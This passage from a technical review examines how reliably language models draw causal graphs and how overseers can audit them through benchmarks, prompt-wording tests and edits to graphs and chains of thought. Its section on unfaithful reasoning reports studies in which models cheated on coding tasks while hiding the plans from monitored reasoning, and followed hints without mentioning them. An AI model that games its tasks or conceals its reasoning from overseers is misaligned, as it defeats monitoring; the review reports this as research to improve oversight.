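Srivastava and colleagues also tried using the data to prune the finished graph, and F1 fell. They concluded that it is better not to prune the graph, but their description of the test doesn't support this. For each arrow, they computed a p-value, the probability of seeing a connection at least as strong in the data if the two variables were independent. A small p-value is therefore evidence for the arrow. But they write that they sorted the arrows from smallest p-value to largest and removed those at the top of the list, which would delete the best-supported arrows first.

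The results fit that reading. Removing half the arrows at random should leave the share of correct arrows about the same and halve the number of true arrows found. That would give an F1 of about 0.49 on the COVID-19 lung graph and about 0.45 on the Swedish graph, but the pruned graphs scored 0.31 and 0.27, respectively. Whether sensible pruning would help is still unknown.

In DMCD, GPT-5.2 drafts a graph, and statistical tests then flag links that the data don't support and connections that the draft leaves out. The program sends this list back to GPT-5.2, which determines what to change. DMCD had the highest F1 on every dataset that KaPatel and colleagues tried, including 0.75 on the environmental data, where the best statistical method scored 0.50. The final graph doesn't show the flagged discrepancies, so an overseer would need the list to check how GPT-5.2 handled each one.

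### Averaging the model and the data

For each pair of variables, Kitson and Constantinou's program averages the probabilities from the three language models with those from three statistical algorithms run on 10,000 simulated records, giving the two sources equal weight. It then draws the most probable arrows, skipping any that would create a loop.

| | Data alone | Models alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
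| Average F1 over 26 graphs | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| True links found | 80% | 60% | 82% |

The fused graph beat the better of the two sources on 22 of the 26 graphs, and the average gain over all 26 was 0.056. The two sources made different mistakes. Among the true links that each source found, the language models got the direction right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the algorithms run on the data. Fusion corrected 210 of the 312 arrows that the algorithms had reversed or left in doubt.

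When the algorithms' evidence for the two directions was equal, the program chose one by alphabetical order, so the 77% is not entirely a result of the data.

The 96% may be too high because the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 the complete network, including the true arrows, when they had it write the new names and descriptions. Some of the names nearly give away the answer. In a graph of accidents on fishing vessels, for example, one variable is "unstable_cargo_loading" and another is "stability_loss". Every prompt, even the shortest, used these names, so there is no clean comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 later judged that the original names gave away about as much, which suggests that the effect was small.

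Only 7% of the models' false arrows were true arrows drawn backwards. Another 31% joined a cause to an effect that it influences only through other variables, and 30% joined two effects of a common cause. The common-cause mistakes would do more harm. A false direct arrow from statins to heart attacks still correctly implies that the drug affects heart attacks, but a false arrow from stress to bad sleep, when night work causes both, could lead a company to spend money on reducing stress that wouldn't improve sleep.

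Most of fusion's benefit came from edge directions that observational data can't determine. Kitson and Constantinou also compared the graphs' equivalence classes, which leave those directions out. In that comparison, the data alone averaged 26.6 errors and the fused graphs averaged 26.2. Fusion was very slightly worse than the better source for each graph. They write that the benefit "remains evident" at this level, but their table doesn't show one.

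On a graph of 11 proteins and related molecules, fusion raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.73, as more of the arrows matched the experts' graph. But errors in the equivalence class rose from 1 to 17, probably because a few wrong directions added or removed colliders. An overseer who saw only the F1 would think the graph had improved, even though the graph as a whole had become much less compatible with the data.

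### Deciding when to trust each source

CauTion, which Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, consults the language model only when statistical algorithms disagree. It works as follows:

1. Three algorithms each draw a graph. Where all three agree about a pair of variables, the program accepts their answer.
2. The program asks the model about 30 of the agreed pairs, and uses its answers to estimate how often it is right. It estimates each algorithm's accuracy by comparing it with the other two.
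3. For each disputed pair, it takes a weighted vote of the model and the algorithms. It skips the model if no answer could change the result.
4. It removes any loops.

If the model's estimated accuracy is a and the algorithms' is b, both above one half, the model's share of the vote is

(a − 0.5)³ / [(a − 0.5)³ + (b − 0.5)³].

If the algorithms are right 80% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time gets 70% of the vote (0.064/(0.064 + 0.027)). The program calculates separate shares for whether a link exists and for its direction.

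On Win95pts, a graph of 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of pairs and were right about 99.6% of those. About 96% of all pairs in this graph have no link, which makes these figures less impressive. But CauTion's final graph had only 28 errors, compared with 40 for the best single algorithm and 69 for the best of the other methods that used a language model. CauTion also had the fewest errors, or tied for the fewest, on five other bnlearn graphs and on a 15-variable graph that the researchers made for the test.

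The method also performed well with five other models in place of Claude, including the small Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy of breadth-first search depended far more on the model. On a 48-variable graph about growing barley, it made 100 errors with one model and 459 with another.

CauTion's weak point is its estimate of the model's accuracy. It measures accuracy on pairs that the algorithms agree about, which are probably the easy ones, and then applies that estimate to the difficult ones. The researchers' own results suggest that the estimate is too high. On Alarm and Win95pts, using the model's answer for every disputed pair gave worse graphs than a simple majority vote of the algorithms.

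*CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest rule. An algorithm and a language model each draw a graph, and the program starts from whichever fits the data better. The model then proposes one change at a time, such as adding, deleting or reversing an arrow. The program accepts a change only if it improves a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes complexity. It keeps a list of rejected changes so that the model doesn't propose them again.

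The data include interventions on every variable, so they can determine arrow directions that observational data alone can't. The score excludes values the experimenter set and measures only how well the graph predicts the other variables. A graph with a reversed arrow will usually predict them badly.

On the Alarm benchmark, the open model Qwen3-32B made an average of 61.8 errors when it drew the graph alone. It made 17.8 as part of CauScientist, which pairs it with a neural network trained for causal discovery. On the Cancer benchmark, the neural network alone found 35% of the true arrows, while CauScientist found all of them.

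CauScientist gives an overseer the most to check, because anyone with the data can recalculate the score for each accepted change. But an arrow in the starting graph stays unless the model proposes to change it, so a mistake that the model shares with that graph may never be tested separately. Also, few clinics or companies have experiments on every variable, and with observational data alone, the score would usually not settle the directions of arrows that differ between graphs in the same equivalence class.

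### What agreement with experts is worth to an overseer

The newest models that drew graphs in these studies include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do. Better models would not remove the other difficulties in using these scores for an audit.

A benchmark score describes a method's average performance on graphs that experts have already drawn. An overseer usually needs a graph because no expert-drawn one exists. If 16 of a graph's 25 arrows are right, the overseer can't tell from the score which 16 they are. Scores also range from 0.93 on Asia to 0.05 on the COVID-19 complications graph, so a score on one graph doesn't predict the score on another.

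The expert graph may also be wrong, and many of these tests can't reveal that. The researchers usually generated the data from the expert graph, so the data would match it even where it was wrong. The simulated data also had no hidden common causes, missing records or measurement errors. Kitson and Constantinou acknowledge that this probably makes statistical algorithms look better than they would on real data.

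F1 counts every arrow equally, but a few wrong arrows can spoil many predictions. Peng and colleagues measured this for CauTion with the structural intervention distance, which counts the ordered pairs of variables for which a graph would lead to a wrong estimate of how changing one affects the other:

| Graph | F1 | Errors in the graph | Wrong predictions | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
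| Alarm | 0.94 | 5 | 38 (3%) | 1,332 |
| Insurance | 0.86 | 13 | 199 (28%) | 702 |
| Barley | 0.68 | 43 | 743 (33%) | 2,256 |

An overseer who judged interventions using the Insurance graph that scored an F1 of 0.86 would get more than a quarter of them wrong. This error rate is more useful than F1 to someone deciding whether to approve an action.

A perfect score is evidence that a graph is correct, but not that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. All nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested drew the Asia graph without a mistake. But the researchers did not ask the models to diagnose a breathless patient who smokes and has just returned from abroad, then change an arrow in the graph to see whether the diagnosis changed.

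## Elicitation experiments: how far the graph depends on the question asked

Before testing whether changing an arrow changes a diagnosis, an overseer should check whether the arrow still appears when the question is reworded. Elicitation bias is a systematic shift in a graph caused by how someone asked for it, whereas random variation makes answers differ between runs of the same prompt.

Suppose an overseer asks a model twenty times whether age affects cholesterol, an arrow that the clinic's graph omits. Ten prompts use wording A, "Does age directly change cholesterol?" The other ten use wording B, "Does cholesterol depend directly on age?" The two problems would look like this:

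| | Arrow drawn, wording A | Arrow drawn, wording B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Elicitation bias | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

Random variation and elicitation bias give the same totals here, but more runs help only with random variation. If the model draws the arrow at random in half its graphs, the standard error of the estimated frequency is √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11 percentage points, after 20 runs, and 1.1 points after 2,000. With elicitation bias, an overseer who used only wording A would see the arrow in all twenty graphs and have no reason to doubt it.

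Random variation alone seems modest. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its graph extraction three times on the same reasoning text. On average, two runs shared 79% of their distinct claims for text from DeepSeek V3.2 and 89% for text from Kimi-K2 Thinking. KaPatel and colleagues ran their hybrid system ten times on each dataset, and its scores generally varied little. Stable scores are weaker evidence than stable claims, because two graphs with different wrong arrows can have the same F1.

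In a gene-ranking task, *When Stability Fails* (2026) found that two similar prompts each produced highly stable lists, but the lists differed from each other. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the gap may be a fair response to a different request. A shift counts as bias only if both wordings mean the same thing. Psychologists call consistency across equivalent wordings parallel-forms reliability, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes how models fail to show it. For example, a model's profile on a personality test can change when the answer options have numbers instead of letters.

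### The order of events in a text

Wu and colleagues, who argue that language models should not decide the arrows in a causal graph, tested whether six models could recognise causal relations in short texts. They wrote each text twice, once with the cause first and once with the effect first. Some models did markedly worse when the effect came first, especially if the text used a phrase such as "pave the way for" instead of "because". The models also did much worse when extra words separated the cause from the effect, missing more true relations and reporting more false ones as the gap grew to 150 words.

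In one example from Wu and colleagues, a paragraph starts with overnight snow, then mentions road clearing, changed bus routes and careful pedestrians, and ends with a traffic jam. The snow caused the jam, but they expect a model to attribute it to something mentioned closer to the jam in the text, such as the pedestrians.

GPT-4o tended to answer that a relation was causal, while Falcon-40B tended to answer that it was not. One model can therefore produce a dense graph and another a sparse graph from the same text.

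In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts. They had models write roughly 2,500 narratives from known causal chains, some in causal order and some in reverse. One reversed story begins with a charity fundraiser, then explains that a wine tasting made it possible and that an art exhibition led to the tasting. These narratives are not hard for people. Three graduate students recovered the right causal order in over 98% of a sample of 150.

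Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether one event in a story caused another. It did well when the story was told in causal order, but its accuracy fell when the order was reversed, and fell further as the causal chains grew longer. Worked examples and chain of thought helped little. But when they asked for the whole causal graph and used a program to read the answers off it, accuracy was as high for reversed stories as for those told in causal order.

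The same thing happened when a story conflicted with general knowledge. For this test, they built narratives from sentences on the web, including some with unusual links, such as one from streambank erosion to higher prices:

| Web narratives | Direct question | With chain of thought | Read off the extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with general knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Conflict with general knowledge | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

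Anyone who wants a graph of a document should therefore ask for the whole graph at once. The result is less helpful for an audit, because the extracted graph describes the story well but is a poor guide to how the model will answer direct questions about the story. Giving GPT-4o its own graph along with a reversed story didn't fix this, as accuracy fell back to about its level without the graph. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may depend less on word order.

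### Two answer options or three

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, 2026) put about 2.5 million questions to 12 open models. The questions covered six published graphs and used five styles of prompt, from bare variable names to worked examples with chain of thought. The style changed how many arrows a model drew, but models drew too many with every style. On Hepar2, a medical graph of 70 variables, the larger models found 59% of the true arrows on average, but only 9% of the arrows they proposed were right.

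All five styles used a yes-or-no question about each direction. In a further test, four of the models instead chose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct edge", with the same descriptions of the variables. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of true arrows found, averaged over four graphs, rose from 8% to 80%, but the number of errors roughly quadrupled.

Changing the answer options turned Llama's nearly empty graph of Munin1 into a nearly full one. Munin1 has 186 variables and so 17,205 pairs, and Llama drew an arrow for 91% of the pairs that should have none, which is about 15,000 false arrows. It found none of the true arrows that run from the second variable in the question to the first, so the order of the names seems to have determined many of the directions.

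The other models shifted less, and not always in the same direction. Gemma 4 31B found fewer true arrows with three options than with two, but made slightly fewer errors overall. An overseer therefore can't apply a single correction for the form of the question.

### How much the prompt reveals about the variables

A prompt can also shift the graph by explaining the variables. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, gave models three levels of detail. The lowest level had only names, the middle level added roles and brief descriptions, and the highest added causal hints. These are the scores, on a version of F1 that allows for uncertain answers:

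| Model | Names only | With causal hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.293 | 0.842 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.706 | 0.824 |

Much of the smaller model's improvement may come from copying, because the hints reveal part of the graph. Comparing the results for names with those for brief descriptions is a fairer test of what descriptions contribute. GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00, but the experiment used only Asia, an eight-variable network that models may have memorized, so the result is not a good reason to expect the same score on a clinic's unpublished graph.

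The more useful part of the paper is its method for querying the language model. For each possible arrow, the program uses one prompt to get the probability that the arrow exists and a separate prompt to get the probability that it doesn't. The two probabilities often don't add up to 1, as they should. The program then records an arrow, no arrow or "uncertain".

The following answers are invented. The rule is to accept an answer if it reaches the paper's threshold of 0.7 and the opposite answer doesn't. Any other result is uncertain.

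| Possible arrow | "There is an edge" | "There is no edge" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoking → bronchitis | 0.90 | 0.15 | Edge |
| trip to Asia → smoking | 0.05 | 0.95 | No edge |
| smoking → shortness of breath | 0.85 | 0.75 | Uncertain |
| bronchitis → lung cancer | 0.45 | 0.50 | Uncertain |

A program that asked only whether an edge exists would have drawn an arrow from smoking to shortness of breath. That arrow is wrong because smoking affects breathing only through disease. Patel and colleagues report that several of the weaker models drew it. The paired question reveals when a model tends to agree with whatever the prompt proposes, but not when it repeats the same error in both answers, such as by giving 0.90 for a false arrow and 0.10 against it.

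The score then depends on how heavily it penalises uncertainty:

precision = right arrows / (right arrows + false arrows + α × uncertain non-arrows)

recall = right arrows / (right arrows + missed arrows + β × uncertain true arrows)

Suppose a graph has eight true arrows. A model draws six of them and marks the other two as uncertain. It also draws two false arrows and marks four pairs that have no arrow as uncertain. With no penalty (α = β = 0), precision is 6/8 and recall is 6/6, so F1 is 0.86. With the full penalty (α = β = 1), precision is 6/12 and recall is 6/8, so F1 is 0.60.

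GPT-4o's score fell by about 0.29 in this way, and gpt-oss-20b's fell by 0.44. The penalties only enlarge the denominators, so no score could have risen, but the size of each drop shows how much of the score came from ignoring uncertain answers. Most models also had higher recall than precision, which means they proposed too many arrows. Patel and colleagues credit GPT-5.2 with abstaining more often in ambiguous cases, but this is hard to reconcile with its score, which stayed near 1.00 even when uncertainty counted as failure.

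### False arrows in the prompt

Some systems also ask how strong each effect is. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, give a model a finished graph and ask for an equation for each variable, such as

heart attack risk = a + b × cholesterol + c × age.

They compared the coefficients with published estimates for seven graphs, running each model 25 times per graph at temperature zero, the setting meant to make answers repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 still gave different numbers from run to run. The small Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly the same numbers every time, but they were usually less accurate than those of the larger Llama, so consistency is a poor sign of accuracy.

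They then added one false arrow to a graph of household spending, in four different places. A model that recognised the mistake could give the false arrow a coefficient of zero and leave the rest alone. These are the distances from the published coefficients, where lower is better:

| Model | Original graph | With one false arrow (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.24 to 1.99 |
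| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.05 | 2.06 to 2.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.55 | 1.70 to 2.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.96 | 0.90 to 1.74 |

Three models got worse, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 got better in all four versions, and in three of them the distance fell by about half. But GPT-5.4 got slightly worse in three of the four at ranking the effects in the right order, which was measured separately.

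The improvement should not reassure an overseer, because a false statement about one relation changed the model's estimates, and the result does not explain why they moved closer to the truth. In an audit, the false arrow might come from an earlier answer by the same model. The effect sizes would then depend on that mistake, and a reader might take the precise numbers as evidence for the arrow.

### When the wording hardly matters

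The best evidence against a large wording effect comes from *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025). A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that must predict through variables people can understand, such as "smoker" or "bronchitis". De Felice and colleagues arrange those variables in a causal graph, which a statistical algorithm draws from data. A language model settles only the links that the algorithm leaves undirected.

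Three language models were each tested with four styles of prompt: a minimal question, one with instructions, one with examples, and one with chain of thought. On the Asia graph, all twelve combinations of model and prompt ended with one wrong edge. On Hailfinder, a weather graph, they all averaged 21.5 wrong edges. The style mattered most on a graph of proteins in human cells, where GPT-4o had 11 wrong edges with the minimal prompt and 8.5 with chain of thought, while GPT-5 had 4.5 with the minimal prompt and 3 with chain of thought. The three styles other than the minimal prompt gave largely similar results.

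But some of these graphs depended little on the language model's answers. In a related comparison on Hailfinder, the algorithm made 22 errors with or without the language model, so no wording could have made much difference there. On the protein graph, where the language model cut the errors from 17 to 7, the wording had a visible effect. The program also ran each question ten times and took the most common answer, which removed some of the random variation.

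The system also searches for documents on each question and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt. Without those passages, GPT-4o's errors on the protein graph rose from 7 to 12, a bigger change than any prompt style produced. An overseer should therefore record the passages as well as the question.

These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues, whose language models produced every arrow without data. Wording probably matters most when the graph depends most on the language model, as it does when there are no data.

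### What the remedies leave in place

Neutral names such as X1 and X2 prevent a model from recognising a published graph by its variables, but they also remove most of what the model could usefully contribute. In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the direction of links in published graphs. Its accuracy fell when they made the variables anonymous and when they shuffled the descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions reduced accuracy much more than removing only the benchmark's name. The answers therefore depended on the content of the descriptions, as an overseer would hope.

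Neutral names are still useful as a check. If a model draws an arrow from X1 to X2 with no description of either, the arrow can't come from medical knowledge, so it probably comes from the format of the question.

Repeated sampling reduces random variation but not elicitation bias, unless the repeats also vary the wording. Mohsin and colleagues ask about each pair ten times, with each variable first in half of the prompts, and accept a direction only if at least six answers agree. If a model always picked the first variable as the cause, a fixed order would produce ten matching answers and an arrow that looked certain. The balanced order would split the vote five to five, so the program would draw no arrow. Varying the prompts in this way guards only against biases that the researcher has thought of.

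Using several styles of prompt covers more possibilities. Kumar and colleagues used five styles and kept only the arrows that at least four of them supported. For the larger models, this made the graphs 45% sparser, but the share of correct arrows rose only from 25% to 33%, because all five styles encouraged many of the same mistakes. Asking several models has a similar limit, since their errors are correlated. Agreement still looked like a better guide to which arrows were correct than the models' stated confidence, although with only six graphs the difference wasn't statistically significant. Stated confidence was at least 80% for 81% of the false arrows that showed an indirect effect as a direct one.

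A developer could also print beside each arrow how often it appeared under each wording, because a single total of 50% could hide either of the patterns in the age and cholesterol example. The prompt must not filter out less likely links. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* prompts models to list only links with a probability of at least 0.5, so a link that a model rated at 0.4 in every run would have a frequency of zero, the same as a link it rated impossible.

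None of these remedies can reveal a bias that every prompt shares. CauTion, Peng and colleagues' system, first has the language model infer the subject area from the variables' names, then inserts that description into every later prompt. If the description is wrong, all the answers may be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

To detect a shared bias, an overseer needs some questions with known answers. The clinic could add twenty pairs of variables with no causal link, such as a patient's file number and cholesterol. If the model drew arrows for six of them under every wording, the overseer would know that even a frequency of 100% is weak evidence of a causal link.

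Such obvious pairs would probably understate the problem. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, models drew a false direct arrow for 40% of pairs with an indirect effect and 28% of pairs with neither an indirect effect nor an arrow in the opposite direction. The clinic should therefore also include known indirect effects, such as that of a drug that protects the heart only by lowering blood pressure.

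## Intervention experiments: whether the answer depends on the stated graph

A model may draw the same arrow under every wording even though the arrow did not affect its answer. To find out whether the clinic's model relied on its four arrows when it answered "lower", an overseer has to change the graph, hold everything else fixed and have the model answer again.

The overseer should first work out what each change ought to do. These are three possible edits to the clinic's graph:

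| Edit | Answer if the model follows the graph |
|---|---|
| Delete the arrow from cholesterol to heart attack | No effect |
| State that statins raise cholesterol | Raise |
| Delete the arrow from age to statin | Lower, as before |

The third edit, which deletes the arrow from age to the drug, is a control for models that change their answer whenever a graph looks odd. Age influences who takes the drug but not what the drug does, so this deletion should not change the answer.

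An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If the model still answers "lower" after the first edit, its answer may not depend on the graph, or it may have restored the missing arrow, as a cardiologist would. Correcting a bad premise makes the model more accurate but the stated graph a worse guide to its answers.

### What edits to a chain of thought have shown

Most experiments of this kind edit a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) treats the question, the written reasoning and the answer as three variables in a small inference graph, and uses interventions to find the arrows. Three of the possible structures make different predictions:

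| Structure | Change the reasoning, keep the question | Change the question, keep the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: question → reasoning → answer | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Common cause: reasoning ← question → answer | Answer stays | Answer changes |
| Full connection: the chain, plus question → answer | Answer changes | Answer changes |

The chain is the only graph in which all of the question's influence on the answer passes through the written reasoning. Editing the reasoning can't distinguish a chain from a full connection, because the answer changes in both.

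*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several of the standard edits. *CRoS* (2026) describes three of them: cutting the reasoning off early, inserting a mistake, and replacing the text with meaningless filler of the same length. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. On most tasks, larger models depended on it less.

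Later results fit that pattern. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy after an arithmetic mistake, and larger ones lost much less. Superfluous steps reduced even the smallest models' accuracy by at most 6%. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length are mostly robust to such changes. These models may be repairing the errors or ignoring the text, and the final answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

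The effect of an edit also depends on where in the reasoning it is made. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each answer was after every step of the reasoning. The answer was often fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. In these cases, an overseer who edited only the last few steps would conclude that the reasoning had no influence, even though an earlier step had decided the answer.

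An edit can also make an answer seem to depend on the stated reasoning when it doesn't. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to an edit depends on where the answer appears in the text. If the reasoning ends with "so statins lower the risk" and an experimenter changes "lower" to "raise", the model may copy the new word. A causal graph has an advantage here because the clinic's four arrows don't contain the word "lower", and the model has to work out the answer from them.

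### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can edit what a model wrote to test whether the model used it, but these edits can't reveal an influence missing from the text. To find such an influence, researchers change the question and check whether the new reasoning refers to the change.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then picked A more often on new questions. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The models almost never mentioned either influence and instead wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option.

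In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason before answering. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

These hints are a severe test because a model can follow one without any working. The damage from arithmetic errors in small models suggests that a long calculation does require working. But omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both and argued coherently for each. The rate was up to 13% for one production model, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and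 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, come closest to testing a causal graph. They identify the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or symptoms, and use a second language model to rewrite the question with one concept changed. They then estimate how much each concept affects the answer and compare these estimates with the concepts that the model's explanation presents as influential. In questions about social groups, some explanations left out the influence of a person's identity. In medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

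The clinic could use this method to check for missing variables. If changing a patient's sex changed the model's answer, a graph without sex would be incomplete, even if the answer responded correctly to every edit of the four arrows.

Training on the written reasoning can make such omissions more common. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model at OpenAI for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model hid its plans but still cheated at a significant rate. Google reports a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share taken without a mention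 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted only the shortcuts in the text would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Baker and colleagues advise against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. A developer who penalised suspicious arrows in a stated graph would run the same risk.

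### Causal-Audit: computing the answer from the graph

A developer can avoid relying on the model to follow its graph by having a program compute the answer from the arrows. The system that Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, describe does this for questions about whether one thing makes another more or less likely. It has no data or documents, so a language model supplies all the causal knowledge. The system works as follows:

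1. Variable extraction. The model copies the cause and the outcome from the question. It separately records whether the question asks about "more" or "less" and whether it contains a negation.
2. Expansion. Starting from the cause, the model proposes up to three direct effects of each variable, marking each arrow "increases" or "decreases". It ranks them by how promising they look as steps towards the outcome, and the program keeps the best two. This repeats up to four times.
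3. Alignment. The model compares each new variable with the outcome, checking whether they concern the same thing, the same quantity and a compatible state. A full match completes a path. If the search comes close without reaching the outcome, the program can add a "bridge" arrow that the model judges plausible.
4. Path audit. The program lists the paths from cause to outcome and discards any that contradict the question's premise. The model then scores each arrow from 0 to 1, according to whether removing or reversing the cause would change the effect. A path's score is the product of its arrows' scores, and the program drops any path below 0.6.
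5. Signed aggregation. Each path gets a plus or a minus by multiplying the signs of its arrows. The program adds up the scores of the positive paths and of the negative paths, giving less weight to paths with bridge arrows. The larger total determines the graph's answer.

Suppose the system finds two paths from statins to heart attacks, with these invented scores:

| Path | Arrow scores | Path score | Sign |
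|---|---|---|---|
| Statins lower cholesterol, which raises heart attack risk | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.90 | (−)(+) = − |
| Statins raise blood sugar, which raises heart attack risk | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.72 | (+)(+) = + |

The negative total is larger, so the graph's answer is "less likely". The program also calculates its confidence in that answer. If W⁺ and W⁻ are the two totals, the confidence is

|W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × ln(1 + number of paths) = 0.18/1.62 × ln 3 = 0.12.

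If both paths had been negative, it would have been ln 3, or 1.10.

When the program uses this calculation, the answer must depend on the graph. If an overseer deletes the arrow from cholesterol to heart attack, only the positive path remains and the answer becomes "more likely". Anyone can redo the sum by hand, which isn't possible in any experiment on a chain of thought.

The sum has weaknesses too, because the scores measure the model's confidence that an arrow exists, not the strength of the effect. Statins slightly raise blood sugar, but their effect on cholesterol matters far more for the heart. If the model scored both blood-sugar arrows at 0.98, that path would score 0.96 and the answer would change to "more likely", even though the drug's effects were the same.

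Multiplying the scores also penalises detailed explanations. If each arrow scores 0.9, a path of four arrows scores 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and is kept, while a path of five scores 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and is dropped, as though there were no evidence for it. Splitting an arrow into two finer steps usually makes an explanation easier to check, but here it can cause the explanation to be dropped.

Lan and colleagues tested the system with three small open models on three sets of questions. Each cell gives the accuracy of the best rival method, which was either a direct answer or one of three styles of written reasoning, followed by that of Causal-Audit:

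| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (200) | 66.0% → 67.0% | 46.0% → 74.5% | 60.5% → 81.5% |
| Science, from WIQA (212) | 56.1% → 67.9% | 41.5% → 65.1% | 56.1% → 60.4% |
| General, from CauseNet (100) | 77.0% → 79.0% | 81.0% → 87.0% | 71.0% → 79.0% |

Causal-Audit did best in all nine comparisons, and several of the gains are too large to be luck. But some of the scores for the other methods are oddly low for questions with only two possible answers. Mistral's direct answers to the science questions were right 31.1% of the time, so reversing every answer would have scored 68.9%, more than Causal-Audit. A score that far below chance probably means the model got the direction of the question wrong, and the extraction step handles direction separately. Some of the improvement may therefore come from interpreting "less" and "not" correctly rather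 than from the causal graph.

### Where the language model still decides

The graph doesn't always determine Causal-Audit's answer. A language model also answers the question after seeing the surviving paths. If the graph's confidence is at or below a threshold and the two answers differ, the program uses the language model's answer. Lan and colleagues report neither the threshold nor how often this happens. The program might use the model's answer in a case like the statin example, which has a confidence of 0.12, and an overseer most needs to check disputed cases like that. The system could easily label each answer as coming from the graph or the model.

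The language model also scores the arrows that it proposed itself. The paper's own case study shows what can get through. The question is how the absence of new fatigue or muscle aches affects the probability of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The system found three paths:

- Having no symptoms lowers overall health, and overall health raises the probability of Chagas (negative).
- Having no symptoms raises the risk factors for Chagas, which raise its probability (positive).
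- Having no symptoms raises the risk factors, which raise the probability of infection, which lowers the probability of Chagas (negative).

Two negative paths outweighed one positive path, so the system answered "less likely", which matched the answer key. But most of the graph's medical claims make no sense, and the audit still gave the arrows scores of about 0.9 to 1.0. If a doctor corrected only the last arrow, so that infection raised the probability of Chagas, the third path would become positive and the graph would support "more likely", which contradicts the answer key.

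The published audit prompt allows only "true" or "false" as a judgement of whether a link is valid, so it's unclear how the model arrives at scores such as 0.9. The prompt for proposing arrows also includes the outcome and an instruction to look for steps towards it. A model already biased towards "less likely" could therefore propose arrows that lead there. The answer would then depend on a graph that was itself shaped by an unrecorded judgement.

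The tests also have limits. Lan and colleagues report the best accuracy from several attempts but don't say how many they made. Llama's 67.9% on the science questions is also the highest score among the twelve settings they tried, though the lowest, 62.3%, still beats the best competing method.

They also excluded every question whose correct answer was "no effect", so the test doesn't penalize a system that draws a false path between unrelated things. If the clinic asked whether a patient's file number affects cholesterol, the system would have to answer "more" or "less".

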